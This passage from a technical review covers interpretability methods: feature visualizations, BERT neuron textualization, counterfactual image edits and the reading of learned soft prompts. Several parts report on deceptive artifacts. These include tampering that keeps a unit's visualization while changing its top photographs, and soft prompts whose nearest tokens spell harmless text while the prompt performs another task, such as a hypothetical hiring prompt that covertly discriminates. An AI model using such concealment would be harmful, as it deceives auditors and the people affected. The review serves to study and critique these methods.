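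The same separation could arise without any tampering if visualizations and photographs excite a unit through different paths in the network. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the output units of an unmodified Inception V1, because each of these units stands for a known category. They made ten visualizations for each of ten categories and measured, at every layer, how closely the pattern of activations for a visualization matched the pattern for photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories.

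The visualizations scored close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualization for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

A visualization that isolates a single cause should score below 1, because photographs of a category also share backgrounds and other incidental features. But this doesn't explain scores near 0 in the middle layers, where units supposedly respond to object parts. The visualizations are also unusual pictures, but that isn't enough to explain the scores either. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with NINCO, a collection of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's categories. Two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object were still much more similar in their activations than visualizations were to photographs, except in the last few layers.

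The result covers only the output units of one network, so it may not hold for visualizations of units in the middle of a network. A visualization could also pass the test and still mislead people. For example, if a unit responds to grass and its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the picture could pass even though it leads people to think the unit responds to cows.

### How much a maximum can reveal

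Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect search could guarantee. They assume that a researcher knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. The researcher must then predict the unit's response to every other input, using any rule. Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest responses is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any unit and any rule, there is another unit with the same visualization for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

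Suppose two units each take a single number between 0 and 1 as input. The first unit's response is 0 for inputs up to 0.5, then rises to 1 at 0.8 and stays there. The second unit's response is 0 for inputs up to 0.2, then rises to 1 at 0.5 and stays there. For both units, 0.2 gives the lowest response and 0.8 the highest, so a researcher could get exactly the same visualization for each. But at 0.5 the first unit's response is 0 and the second's is 1, so any prediction based on that visualization alone is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

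Small neural networks can compute both functions, so it doesn't help to know that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its response never falls as the input rises. If the function is convex (it curves only upwards), the unavoidable error is at least a quarter of the range. Constant functions and straight lines in one variable can always be predicted exactly. Knowing a low limit on how steeply the response can change lets us predict whether a response is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

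This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often trained networks contain such pairs of units. They note that the argument also applies to the photographs that excite a unit most, yet Borowski's participants were right 92% of the time with those. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that the pictures are informative, but they could still be informative most of the time.

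The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 units, Geirhos and colleagues compared earlier human interpretability scores with how sharply the search changes direction as it increases the unit's activation. Units whose paths bent less in the first steps had better scores (the correlation between bending and score was −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path strays from a straight line, showed no relation to the scores. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. If it holds up, training networks to have more linear units might improve visualizations more than a better prior would.

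### Visualizations as hypotheses

Defenders can answer that a visualization only suggests a hypothesis, which researchers must then check. Olah and colleagues wrote that visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding, and they checked one of their own guesses. A picture for one neuron showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several pictures for the neuron, adding a term to the search that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they revised their guess to fur texture. The photographs that excited the neuron broadly supported this guess, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

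Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and combining them with photographs. This avoids the problem raised by the impossibility theorem, because a hypothesis does not need a guarantee. It is a weaker justification for making synthetic pictures, because photographs suggest hypotheses too. Zimmermann and colleagues found that participants shown five photographs and four synthetic pictures together predicted the effect of a covered square no better than those shown only photographs. The experiment tested only that task, and a synthetic picture may still give a researcher an idea that no photograph would.

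A unit's top photographs are not a safe check against tampering. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and colleagues (2024), who changed which photographs excite a unit most while leaving its visualization as it was. A safer check is to alter the suspected feature in many photographs and measure the unit's response. For the dog-fur neuron, this would mean changing the texture while keeping the shape of the head, then changing the shape while keeping the texture.

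### The same search in a language model

The search moves in small steps, but a prompt consists of whole tokens. Poerner and colleagues (2018) therefore forced the search to settle on actual tokens. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, let the input take any values and then measured how far it was from real words.

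BERT, the language model they studied, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so they represented the input as a list of 30,522 numbers, one for each token. A real token has a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, while any other list gives a weighted mixture of token embeddings. They optimised one such input for each of 924 neurons, placing it between the markers that open and close a text in BERT. They also tried every token in the vocabulary to find the one that excited each neuron most.

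The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real tokens produced 1.28, about 3% as much. The optimised inputs were also not close to any real word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.124 to the nearest token embedding. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For one neuron in the first layer, the tokens closest to the optimised input were "triple", "slightest" and "serie".

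Nearest-token projection, which replaces a vector with the closest token, describes these neurons poorly. For 99.7% of them, the token closest to the optimised input was not the one that excited the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues also conclude that single neurons do not encode words, because words produce so little of the possible activation. This is less certain, since BERT never receives such mixtures from real text and the search used no prior. The optimised inputs may therefore resemble the noisy pictures that an unrestricted search produces for images. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs may be adversarial, and in early trials a penalty brought them closer to words. They also tested only single tokens, so a longer text might excite some neurons more than any single word does.

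Groups of neurons gave more readable results than single neurons. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues chose the neurons that the word excited most, relative to each neuron's highest response to any token. They then searched for an input that raised the group's average activation. With 250 neurons, the token closest to this input was the original word in 67% of cases, but with 10 neurons it never was. For "hilltop", the next closest tokens were "rooftop", "horizon" and "buckingham".

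Baeumel and colleagues recognise that the test is partly circular, because they used the word to choose the neurons from which they then recovered it. It still shows that an unrestricted search can end near a real word when the target involves enough neurons. The researchers suggest that in the remaining 33% of cases the group did not encode the word, but the search may also have missed it.

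## Altered pictures that change a classifier's decision

A search like the one in feature visualization can also start from a photograph and look for a small change that switches the network's answer. If a classifier labels a face "not smiling", the search returns a nearly identical face that the classifier labels "smiling". The altered picture is called a counterfactual image, and people compare it with the original to learn what the decision depends on.

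### Why a search over pixels finds invisible changes

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give the usual objective. The search looks for a picture x′ that makes this sum small:

λ·L(f(x′), y′) + D(x′, x)

Here f is the classifier, y′ is the desired answer, and L measures how far the classifier's output is from y′. D measures how far the new picture is from the original picture x, and λ sets the weight of L relative to D. The new picture should also look real, but the formula doesn't require this, so the search can easily end at an adversarial example, whose changes mean nothing to a person.

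The Fast Gradient Sign Method is a quick way to make one. It uses backpropagation to find which way to move each pixel value so that L falls, then moves every value by the same small amount η:

x′ = x − η·sign(∇L)

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 196,608 numbers in a colour picture by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. It labels the picture "smiling" if the total is above 0. A photograph scores −100. Moving each number by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255, in the direction of its weight adds about 197 to the score and switches the label, but nobody would see the difference. Painting a visible smile might change 5,000 of the numbers by 50 each. The squared changes add up to 12.5 million for the smile and 196,608 for the invisible edit. A search that minimises squared distance would therefore select the invisible edit over the smile, even if the smile would also switch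 the label.

In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain why changing a picture just enough to change the classifier's decision often makes it unrealistic. Realistic pictures fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. The decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, runs through the whole space, and the shortest path across it often leaves the sheet.

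### Keeping the search among realistic pictures

One solution is to search through the inputs of a generator g, a network that turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a picture. If the generator has learned from photographs of faces, most codes produce faces. The search starts from a code z₀ that reproduces the original picture and reduces

L(f(g(z)), y′) + λ·D(g(z), g(z₀))

When the search changes a picture through a generator, it can use an invisible pattern only if the generator can draw it. But backpropagation then has to pass through both the classifier and the generator, and the gradients can become too small to guide the search. When Cao and colleagues tried such a search on handwritten digits, the edited picture received the desired label 83% of the time, and many of the edited pictures didn't look like typical examples of the new digit.

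Their own method, LeapFactual, doesn't need the classifier's slopes. It trains another network on latent codes and the labels the classifier gives the corresponding pictures. This network moves a code towards a state that contains no information about the class, then moves it back while adding information about the desired class. LeapFactual repeats this in small steps and checks the classifier's answer after each one. It reached 99% on the digits and changed their shape less. Cao and colleagues also applied it to generated faces, using CLIP to decide whether each face was smiling. CLIP gave the desired answer in 71% of cases after 5 steps and 99% after 20, but the extra steps also moved the pictures further from the originals. They did not compare this with another method.

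The other common solution uses a diffusion model, as some of the inverters for photographs do. The method adds enough noise to the photograph to hide its details but not its layout, then removes the noise while pushing the picture towards the desired answer. In Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, each step draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a bell curve with

mean = μ − Σ·∇L and variance = Σ

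The diffusion model supplies μ and Σ. The loss L combines the classifier's error with two measures of difference from the original photograph. At each step, the diffusion model makes the picture look more like a photograph, and the gradient of the loss moves it towards the new label.

Ordinary classifiers work badly on noisy pictures because they were trained on clean ones. An earlier method, DiME, therefore finishes removing the noise at every step to give the classifier a clean picture. This takes about 1,800 steps per edit. MaskDiME estimates the clean picture in a single step and runs more than 30 times faster.

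### Adding a smile with C-VCE

Oueslati and colleagues propose C-VCE, a method that builds the attribute to be changed into the diffusion model. They trained the model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labeled with attributes such as "smiling" and "young". A middle layer of the network predicts these attributes, and the rest of the network uses the predictions to estimate the noise. A user can overwrite a prediction, for example by changing "smiling" from 0 to 1.

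The method first compresses the photograph into a smaller array x̂ and adds noise to it. At each later step t, the network estimates the noise twice, once with "smiling" set to 1 (ε₁) and once with its own predictions (ε₀). C-VCE exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

ε_w = (1 + w)·ε₁ − w·ε₀

With w = 3, the setting in the main comparison, this equals ε₁ plus three times the difference. C-VCE also uses ε₀ to estimate the clean picture, then calculates how strongly each position affects a classifier's probability for the target attribute. Positions with more than a tenth of the largest effect form a mask, which for a smile should cover the area around the mouth.

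Inside the mask, C-VCE removes the noise ε_w. Outside it, the method removes whatever noise separates the current array x_t from the original:

(x_t − √ᾱ_t·x̂) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

The number ᾱ_t describes how much of the original signal remains at step t. Suppose a value in the original array is 2, √ᾱ_t is 0.8 and √(1 − ᾱ_t) is 0.6. If the noisy value is 1.9, the formula gives the noise as (1.9 − 1.6)/0.6 = 0.5. Removing that noise recovers the original value, (1.9 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 2. C-VCE recalculates the mask at every step and, after the last step, turns the array back into a full-size picture.

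Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, which guides a diffusion model with a separate classifier:

| Measure | C-VCE | L-DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance from the original | 0.0156 | 0.0227 |
| Edits that switch the classifier's answer | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Same person according to a face-recognition network | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Edits in which a face detector finds no face | 2.4% | 3.8% |
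| sFID, a version of FID (lower is better) | 11.42 | 11.65 |

C-VCE alters pictures less than L-DVCE and ruins fewer faces, but it changes the classifier's decision slightly less often. The difference in realism is small at these settings but grows when both methods use stronger guidance, because L-DVCE then produces glowing teeth and white patches.

The classifier used to count the switched answers is separate from the layer that produces the smile. The edits therefore show what the diffusion model has learned to associate with the label "smiling". The classifier usually gives the edited pictures the same label, but it could be responding to the mouth, the cheeks or something else that the model changed along with them.

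### Three conditions for a faithful edit

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, define when a counterfactual image is faithful to the classifier. It must be a realistic image. The realistic images very close to it must also receive the new label, so that the result doesn't depend on one exact combination of pixels. And the change must follow the direction w in which the classifier's score changes fastest near the boundary:

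|cos(x − x̃, w)| ≈ 1

Here x̃ is the edited picture. Suppose a classifier's "smiling" score is three times the amount of smile plus the amount of makeup, so w = (3, 1). An edit that adds only a smile has a cosine of 0.95 with w, and one that adds only makeup has a cosine of 0.32. The smile edit is more faithful because this classifier depends mostly on the smile.

The third condition can conflict with making the edit easy to understand. If the classifier gave the smile and the makeup the same weight, changing either one alone would give a cosine of 0.71, and only changing both equally would give 1. Someone looking at that picture couldn't tell which of the two mattered. Bender and colleagues therefore also want several edits of each photograph, each following one of the directions that the decision depends on.

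### Testing edits on a second classifier

Nobody can check the three conditions directly for real photographs, because there is no formula for which images are realistic. Bender and colleagues use a substitute called the non-adversarial rate. They train a second classifier to imitate the first one's answers, starting from different random weights, and count how many of the successful edits also work on it:

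non-adversarial rate = edits that switch both classifiers / edits that switch the first

If 100 edits switch the first classifier and 60 of them also switch the second, the rate is 0.6. A method could get a high rate by succeeding on only a few easy photographs, so they also report the non-adversarial flip rate, which divides by the number of photographs tried. With 200 photographs and one edit each, that rate is 60/200 = 0.3.

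In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, an earlier version of the work, Bender and Morik (2026) explain that the second classifier has to be trained from scratch so that an adversarial pattern exploiting the first classifier's particular weights should fail to change the second's decision. A visible change, such as a new hair colour, should still change the decisions of both.

The evidence partly supports this. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair on photographs chosen so that hair colour matched gender 98% of the time. DiME's edits, mostly faint changes in contrast, had a non-adversarial rate of 20%. Their own method, DiDAE, which changes one concept at a time, had a rate of 83%. A method called SCE had the highest rate, 96.5%, even though many of its edits covered faces with masks and textures that no real face has. Bender and colleagues acknowledge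 that a meaningless pattern can pass the test if it fools every classifier trained on the same data.

The non-adversarial rate can also be low for an edit that explains the classifier correctly. Suppose a classifier answers "smiling" when s + 10q is above 1, where s is the amount of smile and q is the strength of a fine grain left by one model of camera. The second classifier learned from pictures that almost never contained this grain, so it uses s alone. In a photograph with s = 0 and q = 0, raising q to 0.15 gives the first classifier a score of 1.5 and switches its answer, but does not affect the second. Raising s to 1.5 switches both. If these were the only edits, a method that added the grain would have a rate of 0, and one that added a smile would have a rate of 1.

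The grain edit is the better explanation by the three conditions. Real photographs from that camera contain grain, and 1.5 is far enough above the threshold that very similar pictures get the same label. The score changes fastest in the direction (1, 10), which has a cosine of 0.995 with the grain edit and only 0.1 with the smile edit. The grain edit is therefore classed as adversarial under the measure that stands in for the three conditions, even though it satisfies all of them.

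This objection depends on how the second classifier learns. It imitates the first classifier's answers, so if the grain were common in its training pictures, it would probably learn to use the grain too. The problem is greatest for cues that are rare in those pictures or hard to learn. Leaving out such cues may not matter to someone who wants to know how the first classifier treats ordinary photographs. It matters more to someone looking for that classifier's weaknesses, who needs to find fragile cues.

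Bender and colleagues give more weight to whether the edits help repair the classifier. If changing only a person's gender switches the answer from "blond" to "not blond", they add the edited picture to the training set with its original label, "blond". After retraining, they measure how much of the classifier's error has disappeared on real photographs in which hair colour and gender are balanced. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, for example, removes a quarter of the error. DiDAE's edits removed 35.5% of the error on average over four runs, and SCE's removed 23.4% in a single run. SCE did better on a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, removing 91% of the error to DiDAE's 77%.

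However, altered pictures that are useful for training do not necessarily explain a classifier faithfully. Cao and colleagues trained a weak galaxy classifier on a fifth of the available data, then edited pictures in two ways. The first kind of edit stopped soon after the classifier's answer changed, and the second continued further into the new class. Adding pictures of the first kind to the training set lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding the second kind raised it to 82.4%. They attribute this to the difference between the weak classifier's boundary and the true one. Pictures at the weak classifier's boundary can show where its answer changes even if that is the wrong place, so they are good evidence of its mistake but poor training examples.

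### Correlations that the generator adds

A generator learns which features occur together in its training pictures and may change them together. Oueslati and colleagues tested this by trying to add beards to women, a rare combination in CelebA. L-DVCE changed the beard classifier's decision in 75% of cases, though the beards looked pasted on. C-VCE changed it in only 1.3%, because it mostly left the faces without beards.

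Oueslati and colleagues present this as an advantage because C-VCE avoids unrealistic pictures. But its failure is almost no evidence of how the classifier would treat a bearded woman. When they used C-VCE to change women into men, it removed makeup but left long hair, because CelebA contains men with long hair. A viewer might conclude that the classifier uses makeup to recognise gender, but the generator would remove makeup even if the classifier ignored it.

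Common measures rank such edits differently. One counts how many facial attributes an edit changes. Another, called CD, checks whether the changes follow the correlations in the training data (lower is better). If smiling and lipstick often occur together, an edit that adds both does worse on the first measure but can do better on the second. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that switch "smile" on high-resolution CelebA faces. The method that changes the fewest attributes, 1.22 on average, has a CD of 3.22, while the method with the best CD, 1.68, changes 2.44.

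DiDAE tries to separate the correlated features. It encodes the photograph with a fixed vision model, such as CLIP, and changes the embedding z along one direction v:

z′ = z + (c′ − c)·v

Here c is the amount of the feature in the photograph, and c′ is the highest or lowest amount in a set of other photographs. A diffusion decoder then turns z′ into a picture. For the faces, Bender and colleagues used CelebA's labels to find separate directions for features such as hair colour and gender. A method that moved straight across the decision boundary changed hair colour, makeup and gender together.

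Changing only one feature may not change a classifier's decision. The blond-hair classifier relied on both hair colour and gender, so after an edit to one, the other still supported the original answer. DiDAE produced an edit that switched both classifiers for only 59% of the photographs, compared with 96.5% for SCE.

The decoder can still change more than the chosen direction. Bender and colleagues therefore run a form of round-trip check, encoding each finished picture again to see whether the intended feature moved the right way. They tried this on a classifier that they had trained to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using pictures chosen so that a jet of water gave away the answer. For the water-jet direction, a linear approximation of the classifier predicted that 444 edits would switch the answer. After decoding, 109 did, and 92 of those also passed the check. For a direction automatically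 labelled "hertfordshire", the number fell from 309 to 4.

The check covers only the chosen feature, so other features may have changed too. A classifier of railway cars appeared to use the tracks to recognise freight cars, but the edits that added tracks often rearranged the whole scene and left no car in it. The classifier labelled the empty track a freight car. This suggests that it responds to the scene, but it doesn't show whether adding rails beneath an unchanged passenger car would change the classifier's answer.

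Masks limit the changes to part of the picture. For smiles, MaskDiME initially selects the 5% of pixels where a small change would most affect the classifier's error, then updates this selection at each step. CLEAR, a method by Zeng and colleagues, also selects a region at each step. At the end, it copies every pixel outside the final region from the original photograph, so the background can't change. Zeng and colleagues point out that an unchanged background doesn't show that the region is in the right place.

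CLEAR also weakens the part of the classifier's push that opposes the direction the generator is moving the picture. On the smile task, leaving this part at full strength gave an FID of 4.47. Removing it gave 3.66 but lowered the share of switched answers from 99.7% to 95.6%. Weakening it according to how strongly the two directions conflict gave an FID of 2.18 and switched 99.6% of answers. This improves the pictures, but it could also weaken a cue that the classifier uses if that cue is rare in the generator's training data.

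A mask cannot separate features that occupy the same pixels. For example, a generator that adds lipstick whenever it adds a smile can make both changes inside a mask around the mouth. To find out which one changed the classifier's decision, someone would have to add each without the other.

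## Reading learned prompt vectors as their nearest tokens

Baeumel and colleagues found with BERT that a search over a language model's input vectors can end far from any real token. Engineers run similar searches to adapt a model to a task, producing a continuous prompt (or soft prompt), a short series of learned vectors that replaces written instructions. The obvious way to read one is to replace each vector with its nearest token, but the resulting text can be unrelated to what the prompt does.

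### From learned vectors to words

To train a continuous prompt, an engineer places a few vectors, often about 20, in front of the embeddings of each training input. The model's weights stay fixed, and each step of the search moves the prompt p slightly downhill on the model's error:

p ← p − η·∇ Σ loss(M(p + x), y)

Here M is the model, x is an input, y is the correct answer, and p + x means the prompt followed by the input. Every input in the task gets the same prompt. Each vector in the prompt has as many numbers as a token's embedding, but nothing in the error keeps the vector close to any token's embedding.

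Nearest-token projection depends on what "nearest" means. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (3, 3), and training produces the vector (1.5, 1.2):

| Measure | cat | dog | Nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (lower is nearer) | 1.30 | 2.34 | cat |
| Cosine similarity (higher is nearer) | 0.78 | 0.99 | dog |
| Dot product (higher is nearer) | 1.5 | 8.1 | dog |

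The learned vector lies closer to "cat" but points in almost the same direction as "dog". The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so it tends to be larger for tokens with long embeddings. For example, the embedding of "cat" has a dot product of 1 with itself but 3 with "dog". None of these measures involves running the model, so we can't use them to determine which word, if either, would have the same effect as the vector.

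### A prompt that solves one task and spells out another

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained continuous prompts to solve one task while their nearest tokens spelled out an unrelated text. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and five classification tasks. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large text collection.

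Each search started from the embeddings e of the target text and reduced

task error + γ·‖p − e‖² / L

where L is the number of tokens in the text. The second term holds the prompt near the text, and γ, usually 0.01, sets how firmly. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length from the same starting point with γ = 0, which is ordinary prompt tuning.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, prompt held near a text | Word overlap with the text |
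|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% usually means that one word is wrong. One prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens exactly matched an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. Another rated film reviews but projected to a line of computer code that keeps a number within limits. A wrong word in the projection was sometimes a clue to the task. "Terrible", one of the five labels for film reviews, appeared in several projections for that task. But one of these also contained "GoPro", and a reader who didn't know the task could hardly tell which word mattered.

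The method worked less well with very short texts. With only four tokens, the overlap was below 60%, but with 14 or more it was nearly complete, with little loss of accuracy.

Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five correct descriptions of each task and trained prompts to project to them. These prompts lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, about the same as prompts trained to project to irrelevant texts, so being near a correct description gave no advantage.

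Researchers searched for these prompts deliberately, so the nearest tokens of an ordinary continuous prompt might be more informative, but there are reasons to doubt it. Ordinary prompts also tend to project to seemingly irrelevant tokens, and different random starts lead to different prompts for the same task. Tuning can start from random common words and still work well. If a vector stays close to its starting word, the projection will return that word whatever the vector has learned.

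The result also matters for security. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a continuous prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt's nearest tokens read as a harmless description of the task, but the prompt makes the model discriminate against a minority group. Customers who relied on the projection, or who tested only a few applications, might not notice.

### Why many prompts share one text

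Each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors. If r is the distance from a token's embedding to the closest other embedding, any vector less than r/2 from the token's embedding is more than r/2 from every other, so it projects to that token. In the example, "cat" and "dog" are 3.61 apart, so every vector within 1.80 of "cat" projects to "cat", including the learned one at a distance of 1.30. In a prompt of 14 vectors, all 14 can change within such regions without changing the projected tokens.

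The proof holds for any true distance, but Khashabi and colleagues define their projection with the dot product, which isn't one. As a result, some tokens may have no region at all. If "pet" lay at (2, 1.5), halfway between "cat" and "dog", its dot product with any vector would be the average of the other two, so it could never be the highest. This seems rare in practice, since the searches reproduced nearly all the words in the target texts.

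*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of regions, called Voronoi cells, to turn random vectors into prompts. There, one text can correspond to several combinations of regions, because different token sequences can spell the same text. For example, "cat" might be a single token or "c" followed by "at".

The regions explain why different prompts can have the same projection, but not why their effects differ so much. Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to depth, because a prompt enters the model before the first layer and every later layer can build on small differences in it. They cite theoretical work on deep networks and their own results with larger models. On the two-label film reviews, holding the prompt near a text lowered accuracy by a relative 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5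 billion. But the larger versions of GPT-2 have wider layers as well as more of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, measured how much of a small change the projection reveals in a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They shifted the embeddings of ordinary text slightly in a direction that raised the model's error, then found the nearest token to each shifted vector by cosine similarity. On all six tasks, every shifted vector was still closest to its original token, and the next-closest token was about 0.07 lower in cosine similarity.

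The shifts averaged less than 0.01 per token, so it isn't surprising that the nearest tokens stayed the same. Small shifts can still do damage. When Liu and colleagues tested a model trained on the six tasks against five attacks, four that shift the embeddings and one that alters words, its average score fell from 55.2 to 37.5. The token measurement used a different attack, so we can't say exactly how much damage was done by the shifts that left the tokens unchanged. Continuous prompts can also move much further than these embeddings did.

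### Keeping the search close to words

One remedy is to let vectors move only towards real words. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, did this while training text classifiers on slightly shifted word embeddings, which makes the classifiers more accurate. For each word in a sentence, they took the ten nearest words in the vocabulary and built the shift r from the directions towards them:

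r = Σ αₖ·dₖ

Here dₖ is the unit vector pointing from the original word to its k-th neighbour, and αₖ is how far to move along it. The neighbour with the largest αₖ is taken as the reading. A shift of 0.5 from "cat" towards "dog" ends at (1.28, 0.42), where the nearest token is still "cat", but the reading is "dog" because the shift is in that direction.

In one positive review, the shift that most increased the classifier's error pointed from "better" to "worse". An unrestricted shift in the same review was unreadable, moving the end-of-sentence marker towards "Analyze". On IMDB film reviews, the classifier's error rate was 6.08% with restricted shifts and 6.12% with unrestricted ones. Restricted shifts also gave a lower error rate on three other datasets and a slightly higher one on a fifth.

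The reading is still an approximation, because a shift can mix several directions and end far from any word. To get an actual sentence, Sato and colleagues replaced only the word with the largest shift and ran the classifier again. In one negative review, changing "this" to "that" made the classifier label it positive. The method excludes any change that doesn't lead towards a nearby word. It also needs an original sentence, which a continuous prompt may not have.

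*Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021) lets the vectors move freely but uses a language model to suggest words along the way. Its method, CLOSS, produces text versions of the counterfactual images described earlier. It moves the embeddings of a review towards the opposite label, with a penalty that keeps most of them in place. After each of 30 steps, it passes the embeddings through the classifier's encoder and then through a language model's output layer, retrained to work with that encoder. This gives a score for every token at every position, and CLOSS adds the best new token at each position to a list of candidates. These scores depend on the surrounding words, whereas nearest-token projection treats each vector separately.

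CLOSS then tries the candidates in random combinations. If combinations with "dull" lower a review's positive score by 0.4 on average and those without it lower the score by 0.1, "dull" gets a value of 0.3. The method builds a set of replacements from the highest-valued candidates and stops when the classifier's answer changes. Because this last stage runs the classifier on real tokens, every edit counted as successful changes its answer.

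On short IMDB reviews with the classifier RoBERTa, CLOSS failed 4.2% of the time, and its successful edits changed 3.1% of the tokens on average. It often replaced one or two sentiment words while the rest of the review still supported the original label, which suggests that the classifier relied on only a few words. Pope and Fern also tried skipping the search and taking the candidates from the original embeddings. The failure rate rose to 7.3%, but the edited reviews read more naturally, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, here GPT-2) of 63 instead of 72. They suggest that the search can produce embeddings unlike those of any text the language model was trained on.

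CLOSS uses the optimised vectors only to get candidates, rather than translating them into text. A separate search then produces the final sentence, running the classifier several hundred times. The sentence is therefore evidence about the classifier, but it doesn't show what any particular vector means.

### Asking a model to describe the prompt

A researcher can also use a language model to describe what a continuous prompt does, instead of looking for nearby tokens. InSPEcT, a method by Ramati and colleagues (2024), copies the prompt's activations into a second prompt that leads the same model to describe a task. The results depend heavily on which layer the activations come from and which layer they go to, and most choices produce nonsense.

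In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a translator instead. They tuned prompts of 20 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on thousands of small classification tasks, each with five labels. They then trained a copy of the model to produce the labels from the vectors. On new tasks, its output contained 80% of the correct labels on average, while InSPEcT found none. For a task with the labels drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, the translator listed all five and then added harp, cello and banjo, which look like confabulations.

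They also tried the five datasets that Khashabi and colleagues had used. The translator found every label for four of them and 83% of the labels for the fifth, while InSPEcT found every label for three.

A second translator, trained on more varied tasks, wrote descriptions that could be used as ordinary prompts, and these kept an average of 32% of the continuous prompts' performance. Task performance is a better test of a description than fluency, because a description that makes the model do the task must contain some relevant information. A low score is harder to interpret, because the description may be wrong or the model may follow written instructions less well than tuned vectors.

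The translator is not guaranteed to describe the particular prompt it receives. Nobody knows the true meaning of a continuous prompt, so Kongsomjit and colleagues trained the translator on descriptions of the tasks. If training had also caused a prompt for ranking job applicants to mark down a minority group, its target description would still have been "rank job applicants". The translator also seemed to do well on prompts that performed their tasks poorly. It is therefore useful for identifying the intended task, but its description may give little information about what the prompt actually does.

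### Searching with real tokens

Another remedy is to project during the optimisation instead of at the end. PEZ, which Wen and colleagues (2023) used to find text prompts for images, keeps a continuous vector for each position but measures the error using the vector's nearest token. It then uses the resulting gradient to move the continuous vector. In the example, the nearest token to (1.5, 1.2) by Euclidean distance is "cat", so PEZ measures the error for "cat". If the gradient moves the vector by (0.6, 0.8) to (2.1, 2.0), the nearest token becomes "dog", and PEZ measures the error for "dog" in the next step.

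Measuring the error on the tokens themselves means that the text has to solve the task, which avoids a problem that Khashabi and colleagues describe. If a search scores a vector on how well it solves the task and separately scores its nearest tokens on readability, it can find a vector that solves the task but whose nearest tokens form a fluent text about something else.

But limiting the search to real tokens leaves it far fewer options. The slope of the error at "cat" may not predict the error at "dog" well, and there may be no sequence of tokens that works as well as the best vectors. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tests how much this limit matters. It looks for 20 tokens to add to the end of a prompt so that the model's activations match a target associated with German. Searching over any vectors worked better than searching over real tokens, with success rates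 of 97% for Gemma-2-2B and 93% for Qwen3-1.7B over 30 prompts. With a target twice as strong, the rate for Qwen3-1.7B fell to 70% because the model often produced no text. Its activations had probably become too extreme.

Real tokens don't guarantee readable text either. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for token sequences that have nearly the same effect as an ordinary prompt p*. They collected 100 responses d₁, d₂, … to p* from the language model Vicuna-7B and looked for a prompt p that makes

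(1/n)·Σ (log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p))

as small as possible. P(dᵢ | p) is the probability that the model gives response dᵢ to prompt p, and n is the number of responses. The sum estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two prompts give every response the same probability. Only the second term depends on p, so the search simply looks for the prompt that makes the responses most likely. It uses gradients to suggest token replacements and works through them step by step. The best results came from starting with GPT-4's guess at the original prompt.

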